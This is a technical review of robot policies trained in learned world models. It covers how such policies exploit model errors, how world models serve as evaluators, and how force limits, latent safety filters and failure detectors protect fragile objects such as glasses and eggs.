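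Robot play was mainly meant to improve the world model's training data. A vision-language model proposed tasks such as dragging a towel across a table, and a vision-language-action model (VLA) attempted them, sometimes for eight hours without supervision. The attempts produced many slips, collisions and missed grasps. With six hours of data each, a world model trained on robot play had an image error of 0.066 on missed grasps, compared with 0.080 for one trained on human demonstrations. The difference was smaller on successful movements, at 0.082 compared with 0.084. The most common error in models trained on human-collected data was showing a failed action as a success.

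To explain the good transfer, Yin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may teach the policy some useful behaviour along with responses to situations that exist only in the model. Those situations never arise on the real robot, so the responses have little effect there. For example, if the glass robot's model sometimes left a glass hovering in mid-air, the policy might learn to wave the gripper underneath it. This habit would do no harm on the real robot, where glasses don't hover.

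This could well be right for errors of that kind, but in the other known exploits the model's error affects a decision that the robot also faces in reality, and the hypothesis itself then predicts harm. The G1 had to choose between reaching for the handle and going straight into the lifting pose while the box was still on the table, which is how every real attempt begins. The false grasp in WoVR likewise starts with a gripper next to an ordinary object. Singh's policies started from a normal standing position, and they almost never fell in imagination but fell in every episode outside it. The fast glass policy, which gains from a model that omits breakage, doesn't enter an unusual situation until the glass breaks.

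The training method may explain the good transfer equally well. Yin and colleagues froze a policy trained to imitate 5 to 10 demonstrations, then trained only a small network to steer its choice of movement. Even if the small network learned to exploit errors in the model, the robot was still limited to movements the frozen policy could produce. The G1 policy was trained from scratch, without this limit. Training both kinds of policy in the same flawed model would show which explanation is better.

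In PlayWorld's main fine-tuning experiment, however, success on the real arm fell when a policy exploited the world model trained on demonstrations. Fine-tuning inside PlayWorld's own model raised real success by up to 65% on two tasks, with 20 trials for each version of the policy. Yet Yin and colleagues warn that long fine-tuning can make a policy specialise in the model's errors and perform worse in reality. They advise stopping once results on the real robot no longer improve, which requires real trials. They do not say how many exploiting policies transferred well, so their claim that this happened "often" is hard to weigh. Their observation is good reason not to discard a policy merely because it does something strange in imagination, but the policy still needs testing on the robot.

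### What each repair needs

| Repair | What it needs | Gain in simulation | Evidence on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the exploiting policy and retraining the model (Amigo and colleagues) | Real failures caused by the exploit | Sample rollouts only | 8 of 10 trials, with no unrepaired model for comparison |
| Co-training (Jiang and colleagues) | Real attempts by the improved policy | 5.0 points with equal amounts of data | Only as part of the complete system |
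| Starting near the failure (Jiang and colleagues) | Recordings that lead up to typical failures | 2.8 points | Only as part of the complete system |
| Discounting suspicious predictions (Chen and colleagues) | A hallucination score, learned from recorded successes and failures | 2.8 points | 32 of 40 trials against 29 |
| Unsupervised play (Yin and colleagues) | Many hours of harmless mistakes | Not applicable | Larger gains than with a model trained on demonstrations |

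The easiest repair is to shorten the rollouts. RISE had good results on real arms with short rollouts but did not compare them with longer ones. Short rollouts would not have stopped the box from jumping, because a hand can reach a lifting pose in a second or two.

HaWMPO's network learned from failed attempts as well as successful ones, so methods that rely on a warning signal may still need real failures. A network would have little basis for flagging an intact glass as suspicious if it had never compared a predicted breakage with a real one. Ensemble disagreement needs no labelled failures, but ETH Zurich's penalty kept ANYmal D close to what it already did, which limits what it can learn from imagined practice.

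Physics simulators could supply the missing failures without breaking any goods. A team can first train a world model on simulated accidents, then correct it with a small amount of real data. But simulated failures can also introduce errors. After training on many of them, Singh's model predicted too many falls. To simulate the glass robot's failures, somebody would also have to specify how hard a rim can strike a wire before the rim chips.

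## Tests of whether a world model can predict real robot performance

Trials on a real robot can reveal that a policy has exploited its world model, but they are slow and can break things, so roboticists would like to run most trials in a world model. These trials use imagined rollouts, as training does, but the policy doesn't learn from them. Each rollout starts from the first camera image of a real trial, and a person or a vision-language model judges from the video whether the robot completed the task. Researchers repeat this with several policies and compare the imagined success rates with the real ones.

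A restaurant could use a world model's results to choose the policy with the highest imagined score, which only requires the model to rank the policies correctly. It could also promise its staff that the robot will place 95% of the glasses, which requires accurate success rates. Or it could let people work beside the robot because the arm never hit a hand in imagination, which requires the model to predict rare, dangerous events. A model may do well at only one of these. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a study of world models as evaluators, names ranking, success prediction and risk profile as separate targets, but its key measure is the correlation between real and predicted success rates, which contains almost no information about risk.

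### Measuring agreement

Most studies report the Pearson correlation r, which is 1 when the real and predicted success rates lie on a rising straight line. A model that predicts half the real success rate for every policy therefore still gets an r of 1. Many studies also report the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). Each policy's violation is the largest real difference in success rate between it and any policy that the model ranks in the wrong order relative to it, or 0 if there is none. The MMRV is the average of these violations over all policies.

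Suppose three policies for the glass robot succeed in 90%, 80% and 40% of real attempts, and a world model predicts 50%, 55% and 20%. The correlation is 0.95 and the MMRV is 0.067, both good scores. Yet the restaurant would choose the second-best policy, and every prediction is at least 20 percentage points too low. Rare events hardly affect either measure, because hitting a hand once in 1,000 attempts lowers a policy's success rate by only 0.1 points.

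### Ranking policies

For *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind ran more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a VLA. The VLA had learned from human demonstrations, not in imagination. The world model was Veo 2, a text-to-video model that the team fine-tuned on robot recordings. It takes the current images and a sequence of planned arm positions and generates the views of four cameras at once.

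The tests covered 80 combinations of scene and instruction across five tasks for a two-armed robot, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. Some instructions contained spelling mistakes or were in Spanish. Each rollout lasted eight seconds, and people judged the outcome. The model ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were too low.

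The team then used an image editor to add something unfamiliar to the starting picture: a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle. They rebuilt these scenes with real props to check the world model's predictions. For the strongest policy, the model predicted that the toys would affect its success least, the cloth more and the new object most, and the real trials broadly agreed (r = 0.86, MMRV 0.06). The model again underestimated the success rates. It also compared five policies well when the change was a cloth or a toy, but with new objects all five did so poorly that they were hard to tell apart. In the videos, a policy told to put a pink brush in a bowl reached for a familiar banana instead, which may partly explain the poor results.

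Chen, Leavitt and colleagues (2026) report a similar test in *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models*, published by their employer, the video-generation company Runway. They took starting images from RoboArena, a benchmark with records of real trials, and generated 1,450 rollouts of eight VLAs controlling a Franka arm. About ten people graded the robot's progress in each rollout. The correlation with real scores was 0.95 and the MMRV was 0.033. The simulated ranking matched the real one for the best and worst policies but swapped some of the six in between.

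Runway describes this MMRV as a negligible worst-case error for any pair of policies. But the MMRV is an average, and with eight policies, it can be 0.033 even if the model reverses the order of two policies whose real scores differ by 13 points. The team says the swapped policies performed similarly, and it claims only to rank policies, not to predict their success rates. Even so, it presents the model as a practical substitute for hardware tests on a page that invites readers to request access, so an independent test would carry more weight.

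*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports even closer agreement for six RoboArena policies (r = 0.983, MMRV 0.002). However, its world model was given the actions recorded in each real session, so the policies never reacted to imagined images. This probably makes prediction easier, since an arm that misses a cup often goes back for it, and the recorded movement then reveals the failure. The method also requires running each policy on the robot first.

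#### A hidden reversal in WorldGym

WorldGym is the video world model that World-Gymnast used for training. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) describes an early version and compares it with LIBERO, the physics simulator. The model's training data included attempts by OpenVLA, one of the policies under test. The researchers also tested OpenVLA with random noise added to its actions, which made it fail nearly every time. The table shows success rates in per cent.

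| Policy and tasks | Physics simulator | World model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 91 | 69 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 72 | 56 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 56 | 28 |
| OpenVLA, Long | 47 | 16 |
| Slight noise, all tasks | 9 | 50 |
| Moderate noise, all tasks | 6 | 28 |
| Strong noise, all tasks | 0 | 12 |

The world model underestimated the familiar policy and overestimated the noisy ones. Quevedo and colleagues conclude that it still preserves the ranking of policies, which is true among the three noisy versions. But averaged over the four groups of tasks, OpenVLA's success rate without noise is about 67% in the simulator and 42% in the world model. With slight noise, it is 9% in the simulator and 50% in the world model, so the world model ranks these two versions in the wrong order.

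The standard error of the 50% figure is 15 points, so the reversal could be due to chance. Even if it is, the world model did not show a real difference of almost 60 points. Noise produces movements that are rare in the recordings, and the researchers suggest that the model is more likely to hallucinate success for them. A policy that learns new behaviour in imagination may also produce such movements.

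The later version, *WorldGym*, reports that imagined and real success rates correlate highly for several VLAs. Its project page describes the model as a starting point for evaluation before deployment. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) applies the same kind of test to other world models. In one setting, some of them ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA performed better in reality. So even if one world model ranks a set of policies correctly, another may not.

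### Predicting success rates

World models' prediction errors differ between models and between policies, which makes them harder to correct than a constant error would be. *ViTacWorld* (2026) compared 600 pairs of real and imagined attempts at tasks that involve a lot of contact. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared three policies using only five real attempts per policy on each task. *PrimeSim* (2026) and *DreamTrue* (2026) used physics simulators as their reference.

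| World model | Reference | Average size of error | Tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo | Real robot | – | Too low |
| *ViTacWorld* | Real robot | 12.3 points | 9 points too low on average |
| Both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* | Real robot | – | Too high |
| *PrimeSim* | Physics simulator | 2.8 points | At most 7 points off |
| Comparison model in *PrimeSim* | Physics simulator | 8.3 points | Too low for the best policies |
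| *DreamTrue* | Physics simulator | 7.1 points | 0.4 points too high on average |
| Baseline in *DreamTrue* | Physics simulator | 12.9 points | Too high, mainly for poor policies |

The baseline in *DreamTrue* often predicted a completed task after a failed grasp. The line fitted to its results gives a policy that never succeeds a predicted success rate of almost 9%. The comparison model in *PrimeSim* instead underestimated the three best policies, predicting success rates of about 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7% when the true rates were 79%, 82% and 85%. It ranked the best policy last of the three, although by only one rollout in 300. Its overall correlation was still 0.91.

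Such errors matter most late in development, when a team is choosing between several good policies. The restaurant could correct the predictions using real trials of its current policy, but the correction may not apply to the next policy, especially if it moves the robot differently.

### Searching for dangerous behaviour

Choromanski and colleagues also used Veo to look for unsafe actions, a practice known as red teaming. They generated scenes with hazards such as a sharp knife, a hot object or a person in the workspace. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, filtered out scenarios unless the request was ambiguous and recognizing the danger required both the request and the image.

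In one imagined scene, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a person's hand on its way to the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop that still had scissors inside, which could have broken the screen. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

These examples show that a world model can find real faults before anyone gets hurt, but not how often it does, because the paper doesn't report how many scenarios the team ran or how many alarms were false. It also doesn't estimate how many dangers the model missed. Checking only the model's alarms on hardware can't reveal this, since a missed danger raises no alarm. In both examples, the model had to predict only where the gripper or the lid would go, not how hard they would press or whether the screen would crack.

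Researchers can test how well a world model predicts risk by comparing the kinds of failure it predicts with those that occur. Yin and colleagues did this for the model they trained on robot play, using 50 imagined and 20 real attempts per policy. The imagined and real attempts had a similar mix of outcomes, and their success rates correlated at 0.88. But 20 real attempts mainly reveal common failures.

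Developers of driverless cars have far more real data than robot developers, but they still need to generate rare events. In February 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, announced the Waymo World Model. It is built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and generates camera and lidar data for situations Waymo's cars rarely encounter, such as a tornado. Waymo can check how well such a model generates ordinary traffic against plenty of data from its fleet, but it has very little real data on tornadoes. Some developers limit what the network has to predict. OmniDreams (Wu et al.) generates sensor images inside a driving simulator and leaves traffic and physics to the simulator's own software. A maker of kitchen robots could likewise leave the arm's movements to a simulator, but the simulator would still need a physical model of breaking glass.

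### Models that ignore actions

A world model can fail as an evaluator because its predictions do not depend on the robot's actions. If nearly every recorded approach to a glass ends in a grasp, a network can learn to predict the grasp from the images alone.

Huang, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in *Nano World Models*. They trained three models on a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. One predicted compressed images, and the other two predicted visual features from existing networks, Web-DINO and V-JEPA 2.1. They then gave each model the correct actions, no movement or random movement, and measured how far the last predicted frame was from the goal. The scales differ between models, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

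| Model | Starting frame | Correct actions | No movement | Random movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed images | 0.078 | 0.014 | 0.075 | 0.081 |
| Web-DINO features | 0.312 | 0.834 | 0.834 | 0.834 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 features | 0.206 | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.584 |

The two feature-based models made almost identical predictions whatever the actions were. A planner using them never reached the goal, while one using the image-based model reached it in 25% of episodes.

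*Imagining Before Acting* (Pan, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University master's thesis by a co-author, summarises the finding by saying that world models can "silently ignore actions while producing excellent predictions". The table clearly supports the claim that models can ignore actions, but not the claim that their predictions are excellent. With the correct actions, both feature-based models ended almost three times as far from the goal as the starting frame, so predicting no change would have been more accurate. The experiment also provides no evidence that video models in general ignore actions, since the image-based model used them.

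A model that completely ignores actions is easy to detect because it gives good and bad policies similar scores from the same starting image. Partial failures are harder to detect. *World-in-World* (2025) shows navigation models that drifted or hallucinated when the only command was to move forward. For the glass robot, a model might predict the arm's motion correctly but not the effect of opening the gripper a centimetre too early.

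Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026) propose a test for such errors in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* They change one action slightly and compare the resulting change in the model's prediction, Δ̂, with the change in a physics simulator, Δ. The error is

AP = ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖.

One test measures how well a world model predicts the effect of changing a robot's action. A model that ignores the change has an error of 1. Researchers trained one model on successful demonstrations and another on demonstrations with noise in the actions. Both predicted the next states about equally well, but the second was about 16% better at predicting the effect of a changed action when pushing a cube and 48% better when inserting a peg. The test requires restarting from exactly the same state, so for now it works only in simulation. It is also unclear how closely the score relates to success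 at a task.

### What the model imagined when the robot failed

In *GreenWAM*, Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues (2026) tested their world-action model, which produces a video of the predicted result along with each group of actions. They ran it in the RoboTwin physics simulator, both in scenes like those in its training data and in scenes with different backgrounds, lighting, clutter and table heights. They then reviewed 20 randomly chosen failures from each setting.

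In the familiar scenes, the network correctly predicted 19 of the 20 failures. For example, its video showed blocks ending up in the wrong order, and the arm then stacked them that way. The fault was in the choice of action, so a separate judge watching the video could have caught it. In the altered scenes, 13 of the 20 failures came from misperceiving the scene. Either the video did not match what happened, or it correctly showed the arm grasping the wrong object.

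The same pattern appeared across all the episodes. In altered scenes, the success rate fell from 85% in the episodes with the most accurate predictions to 27% in those with the least accurate, which made up a third of the episodes. A restaurant would therefore have the least reliable predictions after moving its robot to a new counter, when it would most need them.

This test was also easier than a complete imagined trial. The network received a new image from the simulator after each group of actions, so its errors had little time to accumulate.

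### Contact and breakage

*WorldModelGym*, a benchmark from the AI company Reka, criticises tests of physical accuracy such as Physics-IQ and VideoPhy because they judge whether a video looks plausible, without giving the model actions or comparing the result with what those actions actually caused. It also cites a finding from Physics-IQ that visual realism is largely unrelated to physical understanding.

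Contact remains difficult to simulate, even for models built to evaluate robots. In Veo's videos, an object sometimes suddenly appeared while the gripper was handling another one. Quevedo and colleagues show an orange disappearing, and suggest that the recordings contain too few frames of contact compared with frames of the arm moving freely.

Adding touch may help but doesn't solve the problem. *ViTacWorld* predicts touch as well as images. Its predicted success rates correlated with real ones at 0.86, but it underestimated the success rate of one cucumber-peeling policy by 26 points. In *Physical Canvas*, the average correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.89 when the researchers also trained the model on physical state information. The gain was largest for handling a test tube and stacking blocks.

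These tests, like the experiments on robot arms, compare task completion, so a model could do well on them and still mispredict which glasses will chip.

### Testing a policy in the model that trained it

The policies in the Veo and Runway tests had not trained in the world models that evaluated them. A policy trained in imagination may have learned to exploit its model's errors, and the same errors can recur in the test. For example, if the box jumps into the G1's hand again, the policy passes. Wu and colleagues warn that agreement between a world model and reality depends on the policies tested, and that a model tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that exploits its errors. Runway's correlation of 0.95 may therefore not hold for such a policy.

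Testing a policy in the world model it was trained in can still show whether it has learned the rewarded behavior. Sharma and colleagues scored World-Gymnast's policies in WorldGym by taking a majority vote of five verdicts from a vision-language model. Voting reduces the vision-language model's random errors, but it cannot correct for a generated video that shows a success that would not happen on a real robot. The real-robot trials are therefore the stronger evidence for their method.

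*WorldArena 2.0* (2026) trains a policy in a learned world model, tests it in the physics simulator that supplied the model's data, and separately evaluates transfer to a physical robot. Where no good simulator exists, a team could test the policy in a second world model, which would expose errors that only the first one makes. But if both models learned from recordings in which no glass ever broke, a fast policy that breaks 2% of its glasses would score higher in both than a slower, safer one.

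## Experiments on breakage, contact force and run-time safeguards

Since a camera records neither force, friction nor brittleness, a robot that relies on images has to guess how firmly to grip. The margin for error can be small. *Learning Force-Regulated Robotic Manipulation with a Low-Cost Tactile-Force-Controlled Gripper* (2026) gives these ranges for a grip that neither drops nor damages the object:

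| Object | Safe grip force (newtons) |
|---|---|
| Snack chip | 0.9–1.8 |
| Bag of milk | 1.0–3.0 |
| Tofu | 2.0–5.0 |
| Cherry tomato | 0.5–7.0 |

One newton is about the weight of a small apple. A grip firm enough for the tofu would break the chip, so no single setting suits both. Some grippers cannot work this gently. *Control Architecture for Safe Grasping of Fragile Objects Using a Coarse Position-Controlled Gripper* (2026) describes a three-fingered model whose built-in force limit cannot be set below 15 newtons, more than eight times what the chip can withstand. The researchers added force sensors to its fingertips.

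Touch recordings can supply the missing force data, but a network trained on them may still be bad at predicting the moment when an object breaks. The review *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) notes that a brief spike in contact force barely changes the average prediction error, even though a rim may chip at that moment. Large predictive networks also run much too slowly to keep up with contact events.

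Damage is rare in recordings and permanent, and some of it accumulates out of sight. *TacGooseBumps (TacGB)* (2026) gave each policy its own set of raw eggs, so that damage from one policy's trials would not affect another's. A photograph of an egg does not show how often a gripper has squeezed it, so a rollout that starts from the photograph may model a weakened egg as sound.

Physics simulators avoid the problem of predicting breakage by setting a rule for it. In *Contact-Grounded Policy* (2026), a simulated egg shatters when the contact force exceeds a preset threshold, whereas real eggs do not all break at the same force.

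### What touch adds

Most experiments on fragile objects use robots that learned by imitation or follow hand-written rules. These experiments show what touch contributes but do not test training in imagination.

In *SAFE*, Wang, Kamat and Bhansali (2026) put two thin films that convert vibration into voltage on one finger of a soft gripper. A classifier takes the last half-second of signal, along with the motor's current and position, and reports normal contact, slip or fracture. The controller can then tighten the grip when the object slips and stop tightening when it cracks.

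The adaptive controller succeeded in 42 of 46 trials with five kinds of object. Two controllers with fixed grip forces succeeded 33 and 28 times, and each failed every trial with objects unsuited to its force setting. On three kinds of object absent from the training data, the adaptive controller succeeded in 42 of 51 trials. Because a fixed grip cannot adapt during a trial, the comparison with the fixed-force controllers measures only the combined benefit of sensing and adjusting.

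*MIM-VLA* (2026) gives a VLA feedback from the gripper's motor and trains it on demonstrations of the gentlest workable grip. The system grasped familiar breakable objects without damage in 50% of trials, but an unfamiliar raw egg in only 6 of 20. The form of the feedback also matters. In tests with 13 pairs of real objects and squeezable replicas, the unmodified VLA succeeded in 48.8% of trials and the full system in 75.0%, but adding the raw motor current lowered success to 29.2%. Sensors built for the purpose can give better results. *FORTE* (2025) uses soft fingers that measure force and slip, and its best grip control method succeeded in 68 of 70 trials on seven fragile, rigid objects, including a raw egg and a potato chip.

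World models can also learn to predict touch. *TouchWorld* (2026) reports that its model correctly predicted whether there would be contact 86.3% of the time, compared with 70.4% for assuming that the current touch would continue. The predicted area of contact overlapped the real one by only 52.7%. That may be enough to guide a hand towards an object, but it leaves much uncertainty about how hard a small part of a rim presses on a wire. *TacForeSight* (2026) predicts touch in compressed form because generating full sensor readings takes too much computation for real-time control.

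A robot trained with a touch sensor may not need one once deployed. In *PredTac*, Fan and Guo (2026) trained a network to estimate touch from camera images and the robot's joint positions, then gave the estimate to an imitation policy. Across three tasks on a real robot (inserting a USB plug, pulling out a barbed part and turning a valve), the average success rates were 21.1% with vision alone, 70.0% with estimated touch and 72.2% with measured touch.

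The estimate contains no information beyond what is in the images and joint positions, so the gain must come from learning which image details matter, with touch data as the training signal. This can work when contact leaves a visible trace, but it cannot reveal a crack that the camera cannot resolve.

*What is the Better Curriculum* (2026) describes a similar approach for handling cups so fragile that less than one newton of force can damage them. People controlling the robot remotely were too slow and imprecise to hold the right grip, so an automatic controller with touch sensors regulated the gripper while they recorded demonstrations. A policy without touch sensing then learned from the recordings. It could reproduce the gentle grip but still needed the controller to cope with disturbances.

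#### Counting broken objects

Few studies count broken objects separately from other failures. The study that measured the grip ranges for tofu and chips counted any visible crack, leak, permanent deformation or drop as a failure, so its success rates do not separate damage from harmless misses. It counted a chip as broken only if visible fragments came off. *TacPAC* (2026) uses a world-action model with touch to move potato chips, in 20 real trials per method, and likewise reports success per task.

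A perfect success rate can also hide rough handling. *TacGooseBumps* compared two touch sensors, one modified to register sideways force, by having a robot move an egg from one cup to another. The robot succeeded in all 25 trials with each sensor, but a load sensor under the second cup showed that it placed the egg very differently. With the modified sensor, it waited until the cup supported the egg before letting go. A short drop into the cup would also have counted as a success, but a glass dropped that far could chip at the rim.

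### Force and speed limits

The simplest run-time safeguard is a cap on force or speed in the low-level controller, which turns the policy's commands into motor currents. The cap does not rely on prediction, so errors in a world model cannot disable it.

How often a controller checks matters because force keeps rising between checks. Suppose a gripper closes at 10 millimetres a second and each millimetre of squeeze adds 5 newtons, so force rises by 50 newtons a second. A controller that checks 104 times a second, like the one in *SAFE*, lets about 0.5 newtons build up between checks. At 25 checks a second, 2 newtons build up, which is more than the snack chip can bear. Halving the closing speed halves both figures.

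The cap still has to suit the object, and restaurants handle both thick tumblers and thin wine glasses. An object breaks before the controller intervenes if the cap is too high, while a cap that is too low makes the robot drop things or give up on tasks it could have completed safely. The fixed-force trials in *SAFE* show how badly a poor setting can perform.

*FORGE-plus* (2026) combines a force limit with a way to retry after a jam. Its policy was trained in a physics simulator where each object had a breaking force hidden from the policy. With gentle contact, the policy completed about 68% of insertions on the first attempt. The researchers then deliberately wedged a fragile bottle against a rack. The system detected the jam from the pattern of forces, a language model chose a recovery movement, such as rotating the bottle, and the policy tried again.

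In one example, the system detected the jam at 16.1 newtons, below the 23.3 newtons at which the bottle would have broken. All nine recovery trials ended with the bottle in place and unbroken after two or three attempts each, but nine trials are too few to show that breaks are rare. All the trials were in simulation, where a bottle counts as broken once the force passes a chosen threshold.

### Filters that foresee a failure

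A force cap cannot prevent a spill, because a robot can empty an open bag without squeezing it hard. A latent safety filter uses a world model to predict such failures. "Latent" refers to z, the compressed state that the world model computes from each observation.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built the first version in this line of work. A classifier ℓ(z), trained on labelled images, is negative if a failure has already happened, for example if sweets are lying on the table. A second function, V, looks further ahead:

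V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)},

where z′ is the state that the world model predicts after an action, and the maximum is over all possible actions. V is therefore the worst value of ℓ that the robot will encounter even if it acts as safely as it can. A negative V means that failure has become unavoidable. In a simulated test, ℓ turned negative when two blocks had fallen over, at step 28, while V turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

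Reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts produces an approximation of V and a safety policy trained to keep V high. While the robot runs, the world model predicts the result of each action the ordinary policy proposes. If V stays above a small margin, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the safety policy takes over. The safety policy is therefore an agent trained in imagination, even when the ordinary policy learned by imitation.

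For the hardware test, a Franka arm had to pick up an open bag of sweets. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, of which 1,000 showed random movements, 150 successful lifts and 150 spills. The team also trained a deliberately poor imitation policy on demonstrations with a secretly sealed bag, so that the policy learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 with it. In three of those 4, it lost a single sweet.

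The filter did not hinder a good policy, which lost one sweet in 15 attempts both with and without it. It also worked with bags of a different colour and with a black tablecloth. It failed with two kinds of bag from another brand, which were stiffer and held different sweets. In one case it intervened before the spill but could not prevent it. The world model probably recognised the new bag as a bag but could not predict how it would move.

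The filter runs 15 times a second, which is fast enough for a bag that takes a moment to tip but slow for contact between a rim and a wire. It also needs recorded failures. Nakamura and colleagues state that it can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict. *AnySafe* (2025) extends the method so that a user can specify the forbidden outcome with an image while the robot is in use. This would help with a new kind of visible mess, but an image cannot specify a maximum force.

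#### Treating uncertainty as danger

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how an ordinary filter can go wrong where the recordings run out. When a simulated car drove into a forbidden area that the training data did not cover, the world model predicted that it would jump to a safe place. Their filter, UNISafe, therefore measures the disagreement u between several networks and replaces ℓ(z) with

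min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where κ is a positive constant. The result is negative if the classifier reports a failure or if u exceeds the threshold ε, so the filter steers away from unfamiliar situations as well as known failures.

In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull a block from a stack, the task policy alone toppled the stack 41% of the time. The ordinary filter reduced this to 30% and UNISafe to 20%, but UNISafe left 8% of attempts unfinished, compared with 1% for the ordinary filter. A version with a cruder measure of uncertainty failed in 18% of attempts and left 28% unfinished.

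The team tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing the block-stacking game Jenga by replaying 50 recorded sequences that had collapsed the tower. UNISafe led to fewer collapses than the ordinary filter. This is a good test of whether a filter misses dangers, but it cannot measure how often the filter interrupts safe work.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε from recordings of familiar situations, using a statistical method that limits how often such situations exceed it. The method therefore limits false alarms but does not guarantee that failures will be detected. They acknowledge that predictions can also be wrong in situations that count as familiar.

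### The shared blind spot

A filter that relies on a world model can make the same mistake as a policy trained in that model. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action appear acceptable. If the glass robot's model never predicts breakage, the policy learns to move fast and the filter allows the fast movements.

The observations may not contain the information a safety filter needs. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) reports a test in which a real arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and a filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72°C. With only an ordinary camera, the filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With a thermal camera as well, it lifted the pan every time. A simple classifier using the ordinary camera's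 images was right 87% of the time, but its accuracy was only 63% when safe and unsafe cases counted equally, so an ordinary accuracy check would have made the camera look adequate.

The same team tested an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, a world model with only a camera predicted a spill probability below 20%. With a touch sensor on the finger, the model did this for one movement. The researchers then lowered each filter's alarm threshold to a level expected to miss about 12% of spills, and ran 50 trials with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one.

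| World model | Spills with a full bottle | Needless interventions with an empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 7 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| Camera and touch | 7 of 50 | 20 of 50 |

Calibration made the two filters equally safe, but the camera-only filter still could not detect which bottles were full. It kept its spill rate low by blocking most pours.

A world model can fail to represent an obstacle that is plainly visible in its images. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) simulated a ball rolling through a maze with a randomly placed block, and the world model's internal state hardly changed when the researchers moved the block. In each of 600 pairs of scenes, the same push was safe with the block in one place and caused a collision with it in another, but a filter using the internal state gave the same answer for both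 scenes. A better classifier would not have helped much, because the internal states for the two scenes were nearly identical.

They compared this filter with two others. One used a world model also trained on labels of safe and unsafe movements. The other processed the images with a separate network trained only on those labels. All three had alarm thresholds meant to miss 2% of hazards. The figures are percentages.

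| Basis of the filter | Safe actions refused | Hazards due to the block missed | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 30 | 15 | 39 |
| World model with safety labels | 32 | 12 | 32 |
| Separate safety network | 16 | 3 | 72 |

Each filter missed about 2% of all hazards, but the first missed 15% of those that the block caused. A filter can therefore meet an overall guarantee and still miss one type of hazard much more often, such as those involving hands near a kitchen robot. The separate network did worse in one respect, since 6% of its runs ended with the ball touching a wall, compared with 1% or fewer for the others. The experiment used only one simulated maze.

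#### Four ways to look outside the model

Adding an independent sensor is the best-supported reply to the objection. The thermal camera and the touch sensor supplied information that the ordinary camera lacked, and both made a large difference on real hardware. A separate safety network helps when the world model has discarded information about a danger, but only if the camera recorded that information.

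Ensemble disagreement is weaker evidence of safety, as the calibration problems with ANYmal D suggested. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car, then added a slippery area in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement stayed low there because all the networks had learned from the same drives and made the same wrong prediction. In the paper's example, the car hit an obstacle under both UNISafe and the ordinary filter.

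Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the robot observes a moment later. If recent predictions have been wrong by up to a distance q, their filter uses the lowest V among all internal states within q of the next prediction, so it becomes more cautious as errors grow. In the slippery area, the filter intervened earlier and the robot avoided the obstacle. They report fewer failures than with earlier filters in both simulation and hardware experiments.

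This method works only if the prediction error is visible before the accident. The car began to slide before it reached the obstacle, which left time to detect the error, but a glass may break at the first unexpected contact. The comparison also uses the world model's own encoding of the observation. If that encoding leaves out the block in the maze or the temperature of the wax, the prediction can match the observation even though both omit the danger.

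Hard limits on force and speed avoid the shared blind spot most completely, but they protect only against excessive force and speed. A grip limit would not have helped the robot lift the pan or stopped the rice from spilling out of the bottle. A kitchen robot would need such limits for contact, and additional sensors for dangers like heat.

### Detectors that stop the robot

A failure detector detects signs that something has already gone wrong, then stops the robot or calls a person. The fracture signal in *SAFE*, for example, comes from sensors that pick up the sound of a crack. This is too late to save the glass but early enough to stop the gripper from crushing it further. If the robot continued as planned, it might put the broken glass in the rack with the others.

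Wang and colleagues trained the classifier to detect fracture using eggshells and potato chips, and slip using bottles and cups. On grasps left out of training, it scored 0.884, where 1 would mean no missed events and no false alarms. It confused slip with fracture in only 3 of 437 half-second windows. The two require opposite responses, and tightening the grip on a cracked glass would make the damage worse.

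False alarms become a bigger problem when failures are rare. Suppose the glass robot breaks 1 glass in 100, and a detector catches 95% of breakages but also raises an alarm for 2% of intact glasses. In 10,000 placements, it would raise 95 correct alarms and 198 false ones. About two in three alarms would be false, and the worker might stop checking. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but let more broken glass through. Laboratory tests in which failures are common do not show this problem.

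### When stopping is dangerous

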